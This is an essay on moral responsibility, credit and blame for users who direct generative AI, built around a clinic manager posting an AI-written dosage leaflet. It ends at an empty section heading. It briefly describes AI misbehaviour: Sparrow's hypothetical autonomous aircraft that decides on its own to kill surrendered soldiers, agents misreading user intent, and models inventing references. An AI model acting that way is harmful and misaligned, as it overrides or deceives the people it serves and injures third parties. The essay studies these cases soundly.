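# Credit and blame when a user directs an AI system that causes harm

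## What a user does, and what credit, blame and liability require

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code and other material in response to prompts, which are instructions that people usually write in everyday language. The user who gives the prompt decides what to ask for and, in most cases, what to do with the result, but does not choose the individual words or brushstrokes. This complicates the ordinary assumption that whoever makes something gets the credit if it turns out well and the blame if it turns out badly.

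Philosophers disagree about how to revise the assumption. In *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued that AI makes credit harder to earn but leaves the standards for blame unchanged. Other writers suspect that nobody is to blame for some harms done through AI, and call this a responsibility gap. Both positions raise the question of whether giving instructions can make someone responsible for the harm an output does, even if it does not make them the output's author.

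Credit here means the praise or recognition a person deserves for a good result, and blame means the moral criticism a person deserves for a wrong or a harm. Authorship is the status of having created a work's expression. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) observes that modern authorship identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame, and provides a basis for ownership rights. These functions may not all apply to the same person. For example, someone who cannot claim to have written a text may still have presented it to readers.

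Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI system for a leaflet telling patients how much of a common medicine to take. The system returns a page of clear prose, and the manager skims it and posts it on the clinic's website. In one version, the doses are right and the leaflet helps many patients. In a second, the manager does the same things, but one dose is wrong and a patient who follows it is injured. In a third, she gives the whole job to an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as browsing the web or publishing a page, and the agent writes and posts the leaflet before anyone has read it. In all three, the manager is the user, the clinic is the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to work), and the company that built the system is the developer.

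### Instructing, adopting and leaving the system to act

A user can instruct the system, adopt or publish what it produces, or let it act unsupervised. Any one of these may be a basis for responsibility, even without the others.

Instructions matter because they carry the user's knowledge and aims into the output. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) contrasts two users. One is a physician who supplies the current evidence on a treatment and asks the model to put it into language patients can follow. The other knows little about the treatment and simply asks for an explanation. The clinic manager could have pasted in a dosing table from a pharmacist. If she typed a one-line request instead, the system supplied the numbers and she had little means of telling whether they were right. An instruction can also be wrong in itself. In the paper's example, a user tells a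 model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and then presents the result as an objective review. Asking for a foregone conclusion is a fault even if the user throws the text away. Asking for a dosage leaflet is innocent, so if the manager did wrong in the basic story, it was mostly by posting the leaflet.

Adopting an output means presenting it as fit for others to rely on. Germani and Spitale say that users should treat outputs as drafts, and they hold users responsible for presenting poorly verified text as authoritative. They also assign some responsibility to developers and to institutions that let such text into consequential work without checks. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) notes that people still typically decide what to adopt and publish. It ties authorship itself to a person who can defend the work, respond to challenges, and correct or retract it. The clinic case needs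 only the weaker claim that the manager vouches for the doses by posting the leaflet, much as she would if she had copied them from a book. This holds regardless of who or what wrote the sentences.

People can easily vouch for work without looking at it. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and inferred that many of them click through by reflex. Most of those requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so users were not necessarily careless each time they approved one. Still, the figure shows that an approval is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the request, just as the manager's skim is weak evidence of care.

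A user who leaves a system to act on its own doesn't even skim what it produces. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and sorts users into five roles. An operator drives the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. The other two roles are the approver and, at the highest level of autonomy, the observer. (The paper lets one AI agent count as the "user" of another, but here the word always means a person.) It treats the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, since even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each step. So if the leaflet went out unread,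 somebody chose a setup that didn't include reading it. That may have been the developer, the clinic, or the manager herself if the product gave her the option.

Choosing such an arrangement carries a foreseeable risk. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) states that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what their users intended. But low supervision is not necessarily neglect. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports Anthropic's data, new users of the coding agent let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, at around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping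 in when something goes wrong. That strategy suits code that a programmer can test before release, but it suits the leaflet badly because a patient may act on a wrong dose before the manager learns of the error.

### Causing a harm, answering for it and deserving blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four: causal responsibility, the responsibilities that come with a role, legal liability, and moral responsibility.

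Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to have. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. The manager's posting, the wrong figure in the system's output, the developer's decision to release the system, and the patient's decision to follow the leaflet all meet this test. Because so many people meet it, the test cannot settle who deserves criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

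Having to answer for a harm goes further than causing it. On Porter and colleagues' account, once an event counts as an exercise of a person's voluntary agency, others may reasonably ask that person for their reasons. The manager owes the injured patient an explanation. The explanation might be a good one: a pharmacist had checked every figure, say, and the mistake came from the standard reference table the pharmacist used. In that case she has answered for the leaflet and deserves no blame. Blameworthiness requires a further failing, which Porter and colleagues describe as falling short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally owe one another. It makes resentment and demands for an apology appropriate. (Philosophers use "answerability" in more than one technical sense. The sense here is the everyday one of owing an account.)

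The manager's duties depended partly on her job. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty attached to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If the clinic had made her responsible for vetting drug doses but given her no pharmacological training and nobody to consult, she could not have done that job properly, and the clinic would deserve some of the criticism instead of her. The AI system would deserve none of it. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because, they argue, such systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do, and from legal responsibility because no legal system recognises them as persons.

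### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually name two conditions for deserving praise or blame. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over, or freedom in, what they did. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the two conditions as "individually necessary and jointly sufficient".

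The manager controlled whether the page went online, though not which number the system would print for the dose. Nobody forced her to post the page, and she could have sent it to a pharmacist first. For Porter and colleagues, control requires that the person could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome. By that standard, unpredictable output does not remove the manager's control, provided that she makes a decision after the output is produced and before it reaches the patient. The agent variant is harder, because her last decision came before the leaflet existed.

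The knowledge condition is more disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John may need to have been aware of four things: what he was doing, what made it morally significant, what its consequences might be, and what he could have done instead. The manager knew that she was publishing doses, that doses matter to patients, and that she could have had them checked. It is less certain that she was aware of the possible consequences. Some philosophers require a belief about the specific kind of event that followed, here perhaps an overdose. Others think it is enough to believe that someone might come to harm. A person who knows only what Germani and Spitale report, that language models can state false things fluently and confidently, is already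 close to holding this more general belief.

Suppose the manager did not know even that. On the common view, ignorance excuses people only when it is not their own fault. John, for example, might have mistaken the button for a light switch because he threw away the instruction booklet without reading it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act like this, which causes the ignorance behind a later wrong, a "benighting act". The manager's skim looks like one if a proper check would have revealed the wrong figure.

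Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy argue that if the manager did not realise that skimming was wrong, she is to blame for it only if she is also to blame for her ignorance. That blame must in turn trace back to something she did in full awareness that it was wrong. Few everyday lapses have such an origin, so if they are right, most careless people may not be to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers reject this conclusion, though they disagree about where the argument fails. Alexander Guerrero holds that being unsure whether an act is permissible can be enough for blame. William FitzPatrick would blame people whose ignorance comes from laziness or overconfidence, whether or not they see these traits as faults. George Sher and others hold that a person can be blameworthy simply because they should and could have known better. Sher gives the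 example of a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children, gets caught up for hours in a dispute at the school, and forgets the dog. She meant no harm, yet she seems to be at fault.

This dispute affects how far recklessness and negligence can justify blame. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The manager would have been reckless if the system had given her the wrong figure for a dose last month and she had still posted the new leaflet without checking it. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not one noticed the risk. In the case as described, she was probably only negligent. Nearly everyone would blame a reckless manager, but blaming a merely negligent one means holding, against Zimmerman, that people can deserve blame for a risk they never noticed and a shortcut they never recognised as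 wrong. Anyone who thinks AI users remain fully open to blame for careless mistakes has taken a side in this dispute, usually without arguing for it.

### The possible verdicts on the manager

The control and knowledge conditions apply to praise as well as to blame, and the manager meets them to the same degree in both versions of her story. If credit is harder for her to earn, there must be another reason. One possible reason is that praise has a higher threshold than blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that minor wrongs may reasonably earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour seems insufficient for praise. Another, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues hold, is that credit requires effort or talent. The manager's claim also depends on what the credit is for. It is weak for the leaflet's wording and stronger for noticing that patients needed a leaflet.

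The manager was equally careless in both versions, and whether anyone got hurt was a matter of luck, because it depended on a number she never checked. The philosopher Andrew Khoury holds that people are blameworthy only for what they will, never for how it turns out. On his view, she deserves the same blame in both versions, for posting doses she had barely read. Many people still want to judge the outcomes themselves, the help in one case and the injury in the other, and the verdicts below concern those outcomes.

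| Verdict | If the leaflet helps patients | If a wrong dose injures someone | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and blame | The manager deserves credit | The manager deserves blame | Requesting and posting the leaflet ties her to its results, good or bad |
| Blame only | No credit | Blame | Carelessness is enough for blame, but credit takes effort or skill that she did not show |
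| Credit only | Credit | No blame | Seeing the need and meeting it earns credit, and she could not reasonably have caught the error |
| Neither | No credit | No blame | The system did the creditable work, and she lacked the control or knowledge that blame requires |

Small changes to the facts move the manager from one row to another. If she has a pharmacist check the doses, "credit only" becomes plausible. In the agent variant, she can claim credit only for the idea, and any blame is for deciding to let a page of drug doses go out unread. Credit and blame also come in degrees, and the developer and the clinic may deserve some of each.

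Liability is a legal duty to pay or to accept punishment, and it can fall on people who have done nothing blameworthy. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, as when the clinic has to pay for its manager's negligence. Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm even without proof of fault. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped to cause the harm, so the clinic's owners might owe the patient compensation even though they never heard of the leaflet. Blame can also exist without liability. If a nurse spots the wrong dose before anyone takes it, the manager has been just as careless, but no patient has an injury to sue over.

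## The view that AI users earn less credit but keep the blame

The credit–blame asymmetry comes from a short comment article with fourteen authors. Most earlier writing on responsibility for AI asked who is to blame when a system's output turns out badly. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* adds the opposite case, where the output is good and it is unclear whether anyone can take credit for it. Laid out in steps, its argument runs:

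1. People can deserve blame for a bad outcome if they were reckless or negligent in bringing it about, even if they did not intend it.
2. People deserve credit for a good outcome only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice to bring it about.
3. Generative AI lets a user obtain a good text with little effort, talent or sacrifice.
4. It does not stop the user from being reckless or negligent with a bad one.
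5. So a user can deserve blame when a text does harm and yet deserve little credit when it does good.

The standards for blame and credit differ in kind. Recklessness or negligence is enough for blame. Effort, talent or sacrifice is a minimum for credit, and a user can fall below that minimum without doing anything wrong. The article's example of a text that earns no credit is an exam paper that ChatGPT wrote. Its conclusion is cautious: society "might be justified" in holding people accountable for careless errors in AI text that they put to use. (Whether most people actually judge this way is a separate question, which psychologists have tested in four countries.)

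Authorship rules in medical science show the same split between credit and blame. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks every author to contribute to the research, help draft or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept accountability for it. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, a language model can arguably contribute and draft, but it cannot be accountable or approve a paper in the sense the rule intends. An AI system can therefore take over tasks that earn credit, but a person must still approve the paper and accept any blame for it.

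The published version of *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* puts the thesis more strongly, stating that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit". The argument doesn't quite support that. Earning credit still requires effort, talent or sacrifice, as it did before generative AI, but the system now does much of the work through which people used to meet that requirement. A user who still puts in effort, perhaps in another form, earns credit by the same standard as everyone else.

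The standard for blame also stays the same, but meeting it can take more work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that language models cannot assess the quality of the information they use, so whoever vets the text has to pay extra attention. In 2023 they advised against relying on such text for important decisions at all, which would have ruled out the clinic manager's dosage leaflet. How much checking is reasonable depends on the systems' error rate, which has changed. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT got only 7% of its medical references right and invented 47%, and a 2025 study of AI note-taking in clinics in which the system fabricated material at a rate of 1–2%, comparable to human error. A wrong dose can do enough harm to justify a check even when the error rate is 1%.

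The philosopher Dana Nelkin has argued that how much praise or blame people deserve depends partly on how difficult it was to act well. A system that drafts a leaflet in seconds leaves the manager plenty of time to check it, which weakens her excuse if she doesn't. But its mistakes are harder to notice because they appear in the same confident prose as everything else, and missing a mistake like that is more excusable than missing an obvious one. AI can therefore change how much blame a careless user deserves even if the standard she is held to stays the same.

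### Whether credit takes effort

The claim about effort, talent and sacrifice draws on a debate about performance-enhancing drugs. Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, imagined two men who hate training and who each run a marathon in 2 hours 58 minutes. One forces himself through every session. The other takes a drug that makes training less unpleasant, so he trains more often and for longer. Many people feel the second man deserves less praise, on the principle of "no pain, no praise".

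Maslen and colleagues reject that principle. Effort, on their view, is only one cost among several, along with time, money, wellbeing and the chance to do something else. What deserves praise is a voluntary and costly commitment to a valuable end. They suggest that the amount of praise depends on three quantities, roughly as follows:

praise = (cost of the commitment + strength of the commitment) × value of the end

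Cost here means the sacrifice the person expects to make, and strength means how much the person prioritizes this end over others. Because the other factors are multiplied by value, someone who devotes years to an end of little value, such as counting blades of grass, earns little or no praise. The man on the drug deserves less praise than the other man only if all else is equal. It may not be, because he trains for more hours and chose the drug to stick to his plan.

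The clinic manager who typed one line and skimmed the result earns little praise, much as the asymmetry thesis predicts. A good leaflet has real value, but that value is multiplied by her commitment, which was small. She gave up only a few minutes for it, and her skim suggests that getting the doses right was not a high priority.

But the same account can give more credit to the person who chooses the easier method. Maslen and colleagues imagine a researcher seeking a treatment for a deadly new virus. He could do the calculations by hand, which would be exhausting and might fail, or use a calculation tool. They think choosing to do them by hand would be reckless, and that even if he succeeded he would deserve less praise than if he had used the tool. Suppose the manager uses AI to prepare leaflets on forty medicines instead of one, and spends the time she saves going through each with a pharmacist.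 She may well deserve more praise than a colleague who spends a week polishing a single leaflet by hand. It would matter, though, whether using the system was her idea. Maslen and colleagues describe athletes whose coach puts the drug in their breakfast, and note that their use of the drug is then no guide to their own commitment. Nor is using AI a guide to the commitment of staff whose clinic makes them use it.

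So the research behind the asymmetry thesis does not make effort a condition of credit. The thesis itself accepts talent or sacrifice instead, but a person can also show strong commitment by sensibly deciding to save effort. Maslen and colleagues credit talent largely because of the training behind it. An experienced medical writer who gets an excellent leaflet from a two-line prompt may be drawing on years of practice, as a tennis champion does when hitting an effortless shot.

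Susan Wolf raised a more basic doubt in "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980). She argued that people who do the right thing for the right reasons can deserve praise even if they could not have done otherwise, while blame requires that the wrongdoer could have acted differently. This makes blame harder to justify than praise, the opposite of the asymmetry proposed for AI users. The best reply is that Wolf was writing about moral praise for good conduct, while Porsdam Mann and colleagues are mostly concerned with credit for producing something. The manager may deserve moral praise for wanting her patients to understand their medicine, however easily that comes to her, and still deserve no credit for the prose.

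Another open question is why using a tool should reduce credit at all. The usual explanations are that the tool takes over some of the responsibility, that the performance is no longer authentic, or that using the tool is cheating. In *Why less praise for enhanced performance?*, Santoni de Sio, Faber and colleagues challenge all three and look for the explanation in the nature of the activity. They also found a connection between the feeling that enhanced people deserve less praise and a negative public attitude to enhancement drugs, so the feeling may not be a pure judgement about merit. Their approach applies well to AI. A chatbot that writes an exam essay defeats the essay's purpose, which is to show what the student can do. But a dosage leaflet is meant to ensure that patients take the right amount, and it can do that just as well if a machine wrote it. Klenk similarly distinguishes the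 value of the writing process, which exercises imagination and judgement, from the value of the resulting text, so AI puts credit at risk mainly where people value the process.

### The achievement gap in the clinic

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who co-wrote the article, had already argued in 2021 that automation opens "achievement gaps" at work, where people can no longer achieve things they used to. Scripter (2024) explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that they assess an achievement by the value of the output, the person's causal contribution to it, how much the person's commitment demanded of them, and whether the person acted voluntarily.

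The manager's leaflet has considerable value if it helps patients. But Danaher and Nyholm are concerned with the value of what the human's own task produces, and her task had shrunk to writing a request and posting a page. That work still has some value, because there would have been no leaflet without it.

Her causal contribution is weak in one particular respect. She set the process going and she put the result online, but nothing she did made the doses correct. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the philosopher Gwen Bradford's theory, on which an achievement must be difficult and the person must bring it about competently. Bradford takes competence to mean having enough justified true beliefs about what one is doing. The manager believed that the doses were right, but she had no good grounds for believing it. When they turned out to be right, she was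 lucky. (Karlan prefers to define competence by a person's abilities, which would not help her either.)

Karlan illustrates the importance of difficulty with Mount Everest, where climbing to the summit is an achievement but flying there by helicopter is not. Asking a chatbot for a leaflet, which took her a few minutes, is closer to the helicopter flight.

She did act voluntarily, and AI makes no difference there. Danaher and Nyholm themselves rest their case on the other three conditions.

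The conditions can be met to different degrees, and the manager could have met them more fully. If she had pasted in a pharmacist's dosing table, rewritten the confusing parts and compared every figure with the table, the leaflet's accuracy would have been partly her doing and would have taken her an afternoon's work.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues fear that much future work will look like the quicker version. People would supervise systems that write texts and make recommendations, and would deserve blame for the bad results they created or allowed but credit for few good ones. They call this an "odd state of affairs". Klenk describes the asymmetry argument as influential and draws the same conclusion from it, that the more people rely on AI, the more blame they risk and the less praise they can hope for.

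### How automation can spread and swap achievements

Scripter thinks this outlook is too gloomy. Scripter accepts that automation will remove some achievements from working life, but argues that Danaher and Nyholm have not shown that it will leave people with fewer achievements overall. According to Scripter, they overlook two ways in which automation can add achievements.

Scripter calls one of them achievement spread, which occurs when a machine takes over a subordinate task and so helps less skilled people do better at the larger aim the task serves. The main example is medical diagnosis. If software can tell whether a skin growth is cancerous, doctors lose the achievement of working it out, which Scripter concedes is a real loss. But diagnosis matters because it helps to heal people. A rural doctor with the software can now save patients who would otherwise have died, and this doesn't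 diminish what other doctors achieve by saving lives.

One objection is that healing might become too easy to count as an achievement. Scripter considers a "Miracle Healer" who cures every illness by touch, and a company that sells the same power to everyone. Neither the healer nor the customers achieve much. Scripter replies that real doctors still have plenty of difficult work to do after the software makes its diagnosis. Spread is therefore likely where the automated task is only a means to something more important, hard work remains around it, and people are not competing for the good in question.

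An achievement swap occurs when automation frees time for other work that is worth doing well. An economist told Scripter that statistics software had taken over very difficult calculations, and that economists now spend the time designing better statistical models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.

Both patterns could occur at the clinic. The purpose of the writing is to get patients to take the right dose, and a small clinic without a medical writer could now inform its patients as well as a large hospital does. The manager could also use the afternoon she saved to find out which instructions patients misread, though that is up to her and her employer. Scripter leaves open the empirical question of whether such gains will outweigh the losses across the economy.

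Karlan thinks AI itself poses little threat to human achievement, just as sprinting still has a point even though a fighter jet is faster than any sprinter. But Karlan expects AI to make great achievements easier for people who already have advantages and harder for those who do not. *Return of the solo author* (2026), a study of researchers who have gone back to publishing alone with the help of AI, suggests one way this could happen. Senior researchers who use a language model to carry out a project no longer need junior co-authors, who then lose a chance to learn how to write and analyse.

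Scripter's reply weakens the forecast about working life much more than it weakens the asymmetry thesis. Under that reply, people can earn credit for new things, but this does not earn the manager credit for a leaflet she barely read. People may even incur more blame, because a tool that lets them produce work beyond their own expertise also lets them publish mistakes they are not equipped to catch.

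### Whether the argument compares like with like

Most of the asymmetry between credit and blame disappears when writing the leaflet and posting it are judged as separate acts. On the asymmetry argument, the manager gets no credit because she didn't write the leaflet, but she gets the blame because she posted it without a proper check. If she can't take credit for writing the sentences, she isn't to blame for writing the wrong figure either. And if posting the leaflet unchecked deserves blame, then checking it carefully and catching the error ought to deserve some credit.

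| What happened | If it went well | If it went badly |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asked for a leaflet | Some credit for seeing that patients needed one | No blame, because the request was innocent |
| The system composed the text | No credit to her for the prose | No blame to her for composing the error |
| She was responsible for checking the doses | Credit for care and skill if she checked them properly | Blame if she only skimmed them |
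| She posted the leaflet | Some credit for getting good information to patients | Blame for exposing patients to a risk she should have ruled out |

The best reply is that checking the doses was her duty, and doing one's duty rarely earns much praise. This seems right, and it restores an asymmetry in the row about checking. But Maslen and colleagues state that their account of praise concerns supererogatory acts, meaning good acts that go beyond duty. An argument that bases its standard for credit on such acts and its standard for blame on negligence, which is a breach of duty, would produce an asymmetry in almost any job. A pharmacist who checks other people's prescriptions without AI gets little praise for the thousands that were fine and a great deal of blame for the one that was not.

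A more practical reply is that institutions give credit for whole texts. A university marks the essay and a journal prints a name above the article, and neither credits drafting and checking separately. In those settings, a user who did not write the text loses the credit meant for writing it, and checking it well does little to make up for that. But institutions can change this practice. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to disclose whether, how and why they used a language model, and to submit their prompts and the resulting text as an appendix. They did so with their own article, for which ChatGPT had produced a brainstorming document. With that information, readers could credit people for the parts they did.

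### Selecting and revising as skills

In the table, the system does all the credit-earning work of composing the text. That fits a user who types one line, but many users do far more. Hurshman and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the asymmetry article, compare two fictional professors. Smith gives a postdoctoral researcher named Charlie the thesis of a paper, a rough structure and some key references. Charlie writes the draft, Smith criticises it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the argument and the citations before adding her name as senior author. Jones does the same, but with a language model instead of Charlie. Smith counts as an author under the medical editors' criteria even though she wrote none of the text. Hurshman and colleagues argue that if Jones made the same contribution, she is an author too.

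Hurshman and colleagues think Jones may have a harder job than Smith, which would answer the natural objection that hers is easier. Smith can usually trust a human researcher not to make stupid mistakes, but Jones can't trust a language model in the same way, so she has to examine the draft more critically. Because the model cannot be accountable for its share, she may also have to vouch for the whole paper, whereas human co-authors could divide that responsibility. If she does all this, her contribution "may in some sense be more authorial" than Smith's. But Hurshman and colleagues add that a user who does not vet the text is no author at all, and that the analogy may fail in poetry or literary prose, where finding the words is a large part of the work.

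This is compatible with the asymmetry thesis but narrows it considerably. Users lose credit for contributing little, which people can do with or without AI.

Choosing among outputs is a harder case than revising them. According to *What Makes Creation Human?*, a person may write many prompts, generate many versions and make the final choice, yet still mostly explore possibilities set by the system. The paper's test is whether the person's own reasons shaped the work as it developed. The person must form, reflect on and revise those reasons, let them alter what happens next, and remain able to reject the system's default direction. A manager who picks the friendliest of five leaflets hardly passes. One who realises that patients confuse "every four hours" with "four times a day", and has the whole schedule rewritten around breakfast, lunch and dinner, does much better. The paper does not treat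 passing as enough for authorship, but it is a plausible basis for some credit. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly allows researchers to delegate the execution, but says they should set the problem and the criteria for checking the answer, and keep the practical ability to redirect or reject the work.

Whether an AI user deserves credit still depends on what the credit is for. In 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen won first prize for a black-and-white image in a Sony-sponsored photography competition. Big Think reports that he turned the prize down and disclosed that he had made the image with generative AI. He may have deserved credit for directing and choosing a striking image, but a photography prize was the wrong way to give it.

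The credit users get also differs from the credit they deserve. Hurshman and colleagues note that Smith would appear last in the list of authors, with Charlie first, while Jones would appear as the only author for the same amount of work. *Return of the solo author* similarly argues that when a language model does the execution, a scientific paper's author list no longer reliably shows who contributed what. So even if AI users deserve less credit, they may receive more where nobody can see how much the system did.

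### Whether the asymmetry is special to AI

Suppose the manager had asked a junior colleague to write the leaflet, skimmed the draft and posted it. She would deserve no credit for the prose and would still be to blame for posting unchecked doses. Her position is much the same as when she used the AI system, which suggests that the asymmetry belongs to delegation in general. (Some philosophers hold that people can achieve things vicariously, through those they direct. If they are right, she might have a claim to more credit in both cases.)

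The strongest defense of the thesis concerns the colleague who might otherwise have written the leaflet. When a person writes it, that person gets the credit the manager does not earn and shares the blame for a wrong dose. When a language model writes it, nobody at the clinic earns credit for the prose. The developer's staff deserve credit for building a capable system, but none of them wrote this leaflet or knew that anyone wanted it. There is also no colleague to share the blame, although the developer or the clinic may deserve some. Managers already faced this asymmetry when they delegated to people, but with a language model the credit the manager does not earn may go to no one.

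Blame also depends on trust. Relying on a colleague with a good record can be a way of taking care, so a manager who posts a trained pharmacist's draft after a quick look may not be negligent. Hurshman and colleagues assume that a language model deserves less trust than a human assistant, which would mean that delegating to AI exposes a user to more blame than delegating to a person. But whether the assumption holds depends on the task and the system, and the error rates they cite for clinical notes are already about the same for both. If a system is more accurate than the junior colleague would have been, the manager who relies on it takes less risk and has at least as good a case for escaping blame.

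## The view that nobody may be to blame

The asymmetry thesis assumes that a careless user can still be blamed when AI output does harm. Some philosophers think this assumption fails for machines that act with enough independence. Everyone involved may then lack the control or knowledge that blame requires, even though it seems that someone should be to blame. The argument for this "responsibility gap" is older than generative AI, and its two best-known versions are about lifts, robots and weapons.

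### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with machines that do not learn. An operating manual passes control of a machine from its manufacturer to its operator, he suggested, because it tells the operator what the machine will do in normal use. Sometimes the manual is only common knowledge. Everyone knows what a candle does, so people who burn down their own house with one are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

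1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they meet the control and knowledge conditions.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour during use, in response to surroundings that its manufacturer never saw.
3. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. The operator cannot do so either, and often cannot supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
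5. So nobody meets the conditions in step 1 for some of the things the machine does.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will approach the shortest possible waiting times in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias adds that giving up these machines is not a realistic option.

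The move from step 3 to step 5 is the most doubtful. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, because it does not rule out error. But people are often to blame for harms they could foresee only as a probability. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even without knowing beforehand that any child would run into the road.

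Matthias's argument fits language models imperfectly. His hardest cases are systems that keep learning during use, whereas a language model's parameters usually stay fixed while customers use it. But he also includes neural networks that have finished training, because nobody can tell what such a network contains by inspecting it, and its makers can only test it. He notes that software agents work out of their creators' sight, so a creator may discover a fault only long afterwards.

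### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion by ruling out each candidate for blame in turn. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft identifies them correctly and has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the deaths happened.

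The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. A system that learns from experience will also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

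The commanding officer is harder to rule out. Officers who order artillery fire know that shells can go astray, and they are still held responsible for the deaths that result. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that are merely unpredictable, which he thought included the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it.

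The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow thinks an agent is responsible only if punishing or rewarding it could be appropriate, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. Destroying a machine that cannot suffer therefore would not punish it. If a machine could suffer in a way that deserved sympathy, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person's life at risk.

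Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. A child can act independently enough that the commander is not in control, yet be too young to bear the blame. He expects intelligent weapons to be similarly independent but unable to bear blame for the foreseeable future. If his argument carries over to AI users, whether they are to blame depends largely on whether an AI agent is more like a child soldier or an artillery shell.

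Sparrow thinks keeping a human in charge of each decision avoids the problem only for a while, because combat will become too fast for humans to make each decision. He also thinks a version of the problem remains when a fighter pilot makes the final decision but relies on an AI display to tell friend from foe. The clinic manager who posts a dose she cannot judge for herself is in a similar position, except that she has time to call a pharmacist.

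### The wish to punish, and other gaps

Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund could compensate people injured by robots without settling who deserves blame. But people who suffer harm also tend to want a culprit punished. On the standard Danaher adopts, retribution is appropriate only for someone who intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent. If neither the robot nor its makers meet that standard, the result is a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it.

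A retributivist could reply that nothing is missing here, since no guilty person has escaped punishment. Danaher accepts this but still sees a danger, because people who want someone to punish may settle for a scapegoat. The manager could become one. If skimming the leaflet was ordinary negligence, she may deserve criticism, but on this standard she does not deserve the retribution that an injured patient's family might want.

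Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. The first is the culpability gap that Matthias described, in which nobody is to blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can give the people affected an account that explains and justifies what happened. In a public accountability gap, public institutions cannot give citizens such an account. In an active responsibility gap, people fail to recognise or take up their duty to prevent future harm.

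A person can be to blame for a harm without being able to explain how it happened. The manager, for example, may be plainly to blame for the leaflet and still have no idea where the wrong dose came from. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap and worries more about accountability and active responsibility. People who rely heavily on automation may stop experiencing its results as their own, and then fail to notice that others can reasonably demand an explanation from them.

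### An agent with a harmless goal

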